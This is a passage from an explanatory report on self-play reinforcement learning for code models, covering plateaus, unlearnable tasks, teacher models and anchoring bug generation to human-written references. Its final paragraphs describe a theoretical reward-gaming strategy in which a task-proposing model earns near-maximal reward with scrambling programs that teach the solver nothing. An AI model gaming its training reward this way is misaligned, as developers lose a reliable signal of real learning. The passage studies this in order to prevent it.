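Published runs are short, so nobody knows how far this kind of training can go. The 3-billion-parameter Absolute Zero model seemed to level off on tasks like those it trained on, while the 7-billion and 14-billion models were still improving after 200 steps. Chae and colleagues found that the model's outputs became less varied as training went on, which leaves fewer new approaches to reinforce.

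Many self-made tasks are also useless for training. In Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *SWE-growth*, a model made four attempts at each of 63 bugs. It failed every attempt at 47 of them and solved 3 on all four attempts. GRPO learns from differences between attempts at the same task, so it could learn nothing from these 50 bugs (79.4%). Two rounds of self-play raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro only from 28.2% to 29.1%, which is within the variation between repeated evaluations.

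Liang and colleagues got a larger gain by adding a second model as a teacher. When the student always failed to fix a bug and the teacher fixed it at least half the time, the student first imitated the teacher's repairs and then returned to reinforcement learning. Its score rose from 28.5% to 31.7% over the same two rounds. Even a teacher that was slightly worse overall helped, because it could fix some bugs that the student couldn't. With more rounds, scores levelled off at 32.0% when the bugs came from 101 source tasks and at only 33.3% when they came from 1,000. The larger set also led to a lower score on a separate test of command-line work.

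Self-play can also make a model worse. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that created and fixed its own bugs. It improved early in training and then declined, most of all on human-written bugs. The generator had drifted towards hard, unrealistic bugs. Unit tests can show that a change breaks a program, but not that a programmer would make such a mistake.

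To fix this, Choi and colleagues used a set of 900 reference bugs, half of which human annotators had written or edited. They rewarded the generator for bugs that resembled these and sometimes gave the fixer a reference bug instead of a generated one. The average repair rate was 7.0 points higher than with ordinary self-play. A small amount of human work kept the automatic tasks relevant, though some of the gain may have come from practising on bugs like those in the test.

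Wei and colleagues identify a more basic problem: a proposer can earn its highest reward without teaching the solver anything. In chess, a player can beat a strong opponent only by playing well, so self-play keeps requiring better play. A proposer might instead settle on long multiplication and add digits whenever the solver improves. Or, in Absolute Zero, it could write a program that scrambles its input and returns a number from 0 to 4. A solver that couldn't follow the scrambling would still guess an input that gives 3 about one time in five. The proposer's expected reward would be 0.63, close to the maximum of 0.65, even though the solver would have nothing useful to learn.

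These strategies are theoretical, and current proposers may not be able to find them. But they imply that more self-play is not always better. Wei and colleagues recommend basing the tasks on large amounts of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, so that training ends before the proposer finds one of these strategies.
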